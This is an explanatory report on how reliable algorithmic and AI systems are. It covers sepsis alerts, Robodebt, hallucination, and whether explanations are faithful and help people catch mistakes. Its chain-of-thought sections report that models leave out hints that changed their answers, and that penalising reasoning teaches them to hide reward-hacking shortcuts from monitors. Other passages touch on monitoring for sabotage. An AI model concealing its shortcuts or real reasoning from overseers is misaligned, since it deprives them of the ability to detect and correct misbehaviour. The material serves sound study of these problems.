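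The model performed poorly partly because of the new setting and partly because of how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. When the Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, much of the model's apparent predictive ability disappeared. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness had a similar flaw, because cost is a poor measure of illness.

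Other studies link the model's behaviour more directly to its setting. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. The COVID-19 pandemic also changed hospitals' mix of patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

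### Why most sepsis alerts were false

The Michigan results for 2018 and 2019 include the totals and the numbers of alerts and missed cases, so subtraction gives a full count of right and wrong alerts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Most alerts were false mainly because sepsis is rare. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 934, or 159 stays, so only 22 of its 181 alerts were correct.

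The same calculation works for any alarm. Using the terms from the COMPAS dispute, where PPV is the share of flags that are correct, TPR is the sensitivity, FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate:

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

About two-thirds of the same model's alerts would be correct if half of all patients had sepsis, but only about 2% would be correct if 1% had it. Better sensitivity alone would not help much. If the model caught every case at Michigan but still flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, about 70% of its alerts would be false.

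Even a correct alert is useful only if staff did not already know the patient had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly, or one for every 38 alerts. Nurses and doctors also had to look into the other 37, and they may start to ignore alerts if many are useless.

### What Epic changed

Epic had already started work on a replacement when Michigan published its results in June 2021, and it released the new version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company replaced its own definition of sepsis with the international consensus one. Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients.

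*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, while the old one ran unseen in the background. The new version did better at all four, ranking patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, against 65% to 84% for the old one. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, roughly double the old figures.

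Between 74% and 87% of the flags were still false. The base rate also affected how many flags were correct. The new model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, at 92%, but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. In Oregon it ranked them less well, at 85%, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients studied there.

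The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could therefore miss many patients or set off far too many alarms. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### A wrong rule applied to everyone

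Australia's Robodebt scheme used ordinary software with fixed rules, not machine learning, and it repeated one mistake on a huge scale. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits and relied heavily on a method called income averaging.

A person's entitlement to benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. But the tax office's records often gave only a total for a whole period of employment. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights, then compared the result with what the person had declared.

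For example, a student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Her $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight (an illustrative rate), the software calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no income, and bills her for $5,200 that she doesn't owe.

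The department gave people a chance to explain, but barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, reproduces an official account in which averaging went ahead if they did not reply or if they agreed with the employer's figure. The student could truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000 and still get the false bill.

Income averaging is accurate for people with the same pay every fortnight, so testing it only on full-time office workers would have revealed no fault. It fails for casual workers, and for students in particular because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out. In that respect the scheme was also biased, since it penalised people for irregular earnings. A careless clerk might have made the same mistake in a few files, but the software made it wherever the rule applied.

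The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for almost three more years. Its persistence was not an innocent error, since the royal commission's report, in passages that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

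### Why language models invent facts

When a language model states a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They trace the problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a large collection of writing. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows recurring patterns, but birthdays don't. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the collection, the model can still learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like, but 364 of the 365 dates that could complete it are false.

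Kalai and colleagues turned this into a mathematical bound by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. They imagined a mixture of half valid and half false statements, and counted the model as accepting a statement if it gave that statement more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

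- The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays.
- δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and pretraining tends to make it small.

A model that sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly will therefore make errors in roughly 20% or more of what it writes, even if all its training data was true. The estimate is simpler for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

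The next stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who want high scores have reason to train models to guess. If the tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know", because adding a few hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

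Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof counts any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination, so it does not rule out a model that declines to answer when unsure. There is also evidence that models have internal signals of uncertainty, which developers could use to train them to decline.

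### How often they do it

How often a model invents facts depends partly on what it is asked and whether it can look up the answers. Giving a model real documents to search reduces its need to rely on memory, but it can still invent facts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools of this kind hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on falsehoods made by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People without a lawyer accounted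 for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The database shows that the problem is common and that courts are noticing it more often. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

### Different answers to the same question

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random from likely candidates, so the same question can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Rewording a question can also change the answer, because the model responds to the wording as well as the problem. For example, it may give the textbook solution to a famous riddle even after someone has changed a detail that the solution depends on.

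Most tests use each question only once, so they don't show this variation. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured it with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related tasks and gave each task six times to each of 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. The researchers calculated that, given four tries at each task in a set, these models would get all 16 answers right 86% of the time on average.

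The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It did better because its failures were concentrated in a few tasks that it got wrong nearly every time. Four tries at the same task gave a mixture of right and wrong answers in only about 0.4% of cases, compared with about 25% for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model.

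A tester who asks each question once can find Astra's mistakes but would miss many of Luna's. Across all the models, consistent failures and run-to-run variation each caused about half of the shortfall. Success on one wording was also a poor predictor of success on the next, since a model that failed one task in a set was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others.

These percentages do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a service that handles only text may do better. Human volunteers also made mistakes, getting 91% right on the original version of each set, which they were not asked to repeat.

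### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. The original Epic sepsis model was right in 30,618 of the 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, or 80%. Software that never raised an alert would have been right in 93% of them, but it would have missed every case of sepsis. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, and it depends mostly on the many stays without sepsis.

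Someone who runs an AI system can estimate harm more directly:

harmful errors = uses × error rate × share nobody catches × share of those that do damage

Suppose a city's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month with 98% accuracy, so 1,000 answers are wrong. If residents notice half of these errors, and one in ten of the unnoticed errors leads to a fine or a missed deadline, 50 people are harmed each month. If use doubles and accuracy stays the same, 100 people are harmed. The share of errors that people notice is the hardest of these numbers to know, because even trained reviewers miss errors and the share may differ between kinds of mistakes.

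Systems with the same error rate can also affect people differently. A system that is wrong 2% of the time at random gives most users an occasional bad answer. If it is always wrong for the same 2% of users, trying again does not help them. Robodebt was consistently wrong in this way for many people with irregular pay. Errors also build up when one step depends on another. An AI agent that completes each of 20 steps correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, will finish without an error only about 67% of the time.

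A vendor's information sheet cannot provide these numbers, because they depend on the local base rate, the local users and how staff respond to each output. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the sepsis model on their own patients. It would have been ideal to run both versions without showing staff the alerts and compare them before either influenced treatment, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

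## Do explanations of AI decisions describe what the system really did?

A bank's refusal letter helps an applicant only if the reason it gives is what caused the refusal. There are three main ways to explain a model's decision. If the model is simple enough, a person can follow the whole calculation. If it is too complex for that, engineers can run a second calculation afterwards to estimate which inputs mattered. A language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. Only the first way guarantees that the explanation matches the model's calculation.

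### Dividing a score among its inputs

One of the most widely used methods for explaining a score afterwards comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to share a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to AI models by treating the inputs, or features, as the players.

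Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 25. One woman's short time in her job (A) and existing loan (B) both raise her score. The model's score is 10 with neither feature, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 20 points, from 10 to 30. Adding it after B raises the score by 40 points, from 20 to 60. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its effects in both orders, so A's value is 30. B adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values and the starting score of 10 add up to 60.

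The same averaging works for any number of features:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

- φᵢ is the credit for feature i.
- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that leaves out i, and the sum runs over every such set.
- v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S.

Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so software often estimates the average from a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap, usually with values from other applicants. The choice of those applicants changes how much credit each feature gets.

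Even exact credits leave out a lot. The table compares the woman's model with another one that works differently.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Second model | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Both models produce the same explanation. But suppose the woman proves that the bank has the wrong start date for her job, which removes A. Under the first model her score drops to 20 and she gets the loan, but under the second it drops to 30 and the bank still refuses her. The credits divide up her current score but do not predict what would happen if one fact changed.

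Explanations reveal even less about causes in the outside world. Short job tenure may be correlated with missed payments only because layoffs cause both. Even an exact attribution cannot show that engineers chose the wrong thing to predict. An attribution for the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have correctly listed which inputs raised a patient's score, and the algorithm would still have been biased.

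### Heat maps and methods that disagree

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. A simple version measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A radiologist who sees a red patch over a shadow on the lung may conclude that the model found the tumour.

An early test showed that some of these maps had little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This leaves a model unable to recognise anything, so a map of what it had learned should change completely. Simple pixel-sensitivity maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, another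 method, barely changed as the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without learning anything. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", which probably made the flaw easy to miss.

Passing this test proves little by itself, because maps of random noise also score well on it, as Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023).

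Different methods also produce different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six popular methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into the problem at work. The loan example shows one way this can happen. Adding A to a blank application raises the score by 20, removing A from the full application lowers it by 40, and the Shapley credit is 30. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A bank free to choose among them can report whichever makes its decision look most reasonable.

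Another check is to compare a system's explanations with what experts would have highlighted. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, tested a system that rates surgeons' stitching from video and highlights the moments that matter most. They used videos from three hospitals in the United States and Germany, on which trained raters had marked moments of poor technique. The highlights often matched the raters' marks, but were less reliable for some groups of surgeons than for others. Training the system on the raters' marks reduced this gap and also improved its ratings. This comparison measures whether a highlight is sensible, not whether it shows what the system based its rating on. For example, if the system had rated surgeons by the lighting in the room, a faithful highlight would not have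 matched the experts' marks.

### The case for models people can read

Some researchers think it is a mistake to explain complex models after the fact. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by more than 40 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if a simpler model matched a complex one in every respect, the complex one would already be understood and need no explanation. So either the explanation differs from the model somewhere, or we don't know how faithful it is. This argument has limited force, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about one decision. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help engineers find faults, but object to using them to win the trust of people who cannot check the explanations.

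Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). One of her examples used the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. A program searched the data for a short list of rules, and the resulting model predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

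- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check every fact it uses, and a lawyer can object that the first rule treats young men more harshly than young women. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

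The usual reply is that complex models are sometimes more accurate, and a less accurate model also harms people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that provides evidence for both sides. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, a neural network gave the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still decided against using the network on patients, because a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It had learned this because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die. A doctor who relied on the pattern might have sent them home. The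 network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there.

Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model of pneumonia risk that ranked patients about as well as the best complex models they tried. Doctors could see the asthma pattern in the model and remove it.

How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore seems to depend on the data. When the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past offences, a well-built readable model often loses little or none. With photographs and ordinary language, no fully readable model comes close to the best neural networks. Epic switched to a more flexible sepsis model but changed its definition of sepsis at the same time, so the switch does not show how much the extra complexity helped. A bank or hospital can measure the difference on its own data by building both kinds of model and comparing them.

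A readable model can still be wrong, as Robodebt's averaging rule was, although anyone could have worked through it on paper.

### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they give an answer. These steps read like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether they are, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would include the hint.

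Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, readers would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so extra detail is no reason to trust an explanation.

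Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of hints, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user, for example. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% in their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer learns much less than a developer who can also read the reasoning.

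These percentages are less exact than they look. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Multiple-choice hints may also make models look less faithful than they would on longer tasks, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about it, but a complicated plan is probably harder to carry out without writing out the steps.

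*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concedes that monitoring a model's written reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but recommends doing it alongside other safety methods. Defenders of written reasoning argue that a monitor looking for sabotage needs only some sign of it, not a full account of every influence on the model. The agents' written reasoning gave investigators evidence of this kind after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

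*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also supports the distinction between faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring. It describes training three small models to write shorter reasoning. Faithfulness mostly fell, but the reasoning mostly remained useful for monitoring, and some methods shortened it by 40% to 65% with no loss of faithfulness. Monitoring requires models to keep reasoning in words, which they may not continue to do. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

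### What happens when training penalises the explanation

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If they also penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, training favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if a grader reads about a shortcut in its reasoning. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time, they earn 0.4 points on average. A shortcut earns 0.5 points if the model mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't, and training strengthens whatever earns more. OpenAI reported this effect in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), where penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

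Google later estimated the size of the effect from a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. It did not use the run for any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording.

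For illustration, suppose the model took shortcuts on 100 of 1,000 tasks at the start, and that this number also rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Honest solutions | 900 | 874 |

A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a drop from 89 to 80 and think the model was improving. Reasoning that mentioned no shortcut would also become weaker evidence that the model hadn't used one. About one such case in 80 would conceal a shortcut at the start (11 of 911), and about one in 20 would by the end (46 of 920). Written reasoning is useful evidence partly because training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. Once training does, reasoning that mentions no shortcut may come from a model that used none or from one that has learned not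 to mention them.

Rewarding better explanations can have a similar problem. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that training vision-language models for accuracy often made their reasoning less faithful. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers with reasoning that supported them. This helped keep answers and reasoning consistent, but the models could also learn shortcuts that earned the reward without learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

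A small amount of training pressure on a model's written reasoning may do no measurable damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the written reasoning during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It noted that the affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

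The reviewer's remaining worry was rare statements. If a wish for power appeared in one of a model's 1,000 attempts, and the grader marked down only such attempts, training could suppress these statements without changing the model's overall monitoring score. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Redwood Research also judged that OpenAI's evidence looked reasonable to a reader who trusted the company, but was "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspected it of reporting selectively.

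## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Even an explanation that exactly matches a model's calculation helps only if the person reading it notices when the advice is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow it. A useful explanation makes people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. If people follow both more often, the explanation has only made the system more persuasive.

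### Why better accuracy is not enough

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them catch mistakes. For a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

- p is the share of cases in which the system is right.
- a is how often the person follows right advice.
- b is how often the person follows wrong advice.

The table uses invented figures to compare two kinds of explanation.

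| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78% | 67.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 60% | 84% | 67.5% |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 85% | 30% | 82% | 77.5% |

When the system is right 80% of the time, the persuasive explanation gives the highest accuracy, so it would look best in a trial that measured only that. But if the system gets worse, for example because a hospital's patients change, the persuasive explanation is no better than no explanation.

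Researchers want people to avoid both over-reliance, which is following an AI's wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting its right advice. They call this goal appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured it. In most of them, people answered once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The most informative cases are those where the first answer conflicts with the advice. In these cases, people gain from the advice if they switch from a wrong answer to the right one, and they catch a mistake if they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Trust ratings can't replace this measurement, because people may trust a system simply for agreeing with them.

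In an experiment on used-car prices, explanations seem mainly to have made an AI's advice more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but the researchers concluded that this was because people followed the advice more, whether or not it was right. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments from the car's photographs and from its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

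### A trial with deliberately biased AI

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice an obvious flaw in an AI model when an explanation pointed to it. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, the clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

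Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either the predictions alone or the predictions with heat maps explaining them. The table shows how accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points.

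| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps explaining its predictions highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood them had good reason to reject the prediction. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the flaws were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

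With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm from the biased models, or none of it, but very probably not all of it. This result is a problem for US Food and Drug Administration guidance, which asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

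Accuracy with the biased models did not drop further when clinicians saw the heat maps, though it should have if the maps had only made the AI more persuasive. Many clinicians may therefore have ignored the maps or not known how to read them. They were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. People may also take less care when answering a survey than they would with a patient.

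### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favorable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from scans and a short description, which produced 2,020 assessments. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups of 23 to 30 people. One group had no AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different form: a bare answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

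Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. The table gives ranges for following advice because the results varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Accuracy of the model alone | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
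|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors spot the model's errors, and it may have done so compared with the list. But the reasoning group's 7.2-point advantage over the bare-answer group came mostly from cases where the advice was right. With reasoning, the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases and radiologists followed that correct advice at least 90.8% of the time, so they answered at least 72.6% of all cases correctly by following it. With a bare answer, the model was right on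 15 cases and radiologists followed it at most 90.1% of the time, which gives at most 67.6%. The difference accounts for at least 5 of the 7.2 points.

Part of the benefit therefore came from the model itself, which did slightly better when it reasoned step by step. To separate this from the effect of showing people the reasoning, the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step reasoning then had no significant effect, but this check also removed the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. A statistical adjustment that kept all the cases still favoured the reasoning. The rates for wrong advice are uncertain, because the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

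The model alone did better than all four groups of radiologists. On these cases, a radiologist who copied all its answers would have scored higher than the average radiologist who used their own judgment, but would have caught none of the model's mistakes.

### Skin lesions and brain scans

Two skin cancer studies by much the same team differed on whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes. Both used a system that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. For example, it names black dots at the edge of a lesion and outlines them.

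The first study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), had 116 clinicians diagnose images in three phases. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation as well. The last increase could easily be due to chance. But the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Clinicians agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them. That rise could also be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes.

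The second study, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a gain. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% with explanations, or 2.8 points. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The researchers suggest three reasons why this study found a gain and the first did not:

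- The dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas those in the first study also had to rate their confidence and trust.
- The AI was more accurate, at 86.5% compared with 81%.
- It showed only the explanation it was most confident in, instead of all of them.

Some of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second time, because the dermatologists always saw the explanations on images they had already diagnosed. The researchers think this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The two results, 0.9 and 2.8 points, are also not far apart, and chance could account for some of the difference.

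Explanations helped neurosurgeons little in one study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added as an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

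This study also shows how a review can overstate the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues report that explainable AI improved diagnostic decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured them directly, citing the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. But the neurosurgeons gained 5.2 of those 6 percentage points from the AI's prediction alone, before they saw any explanation.

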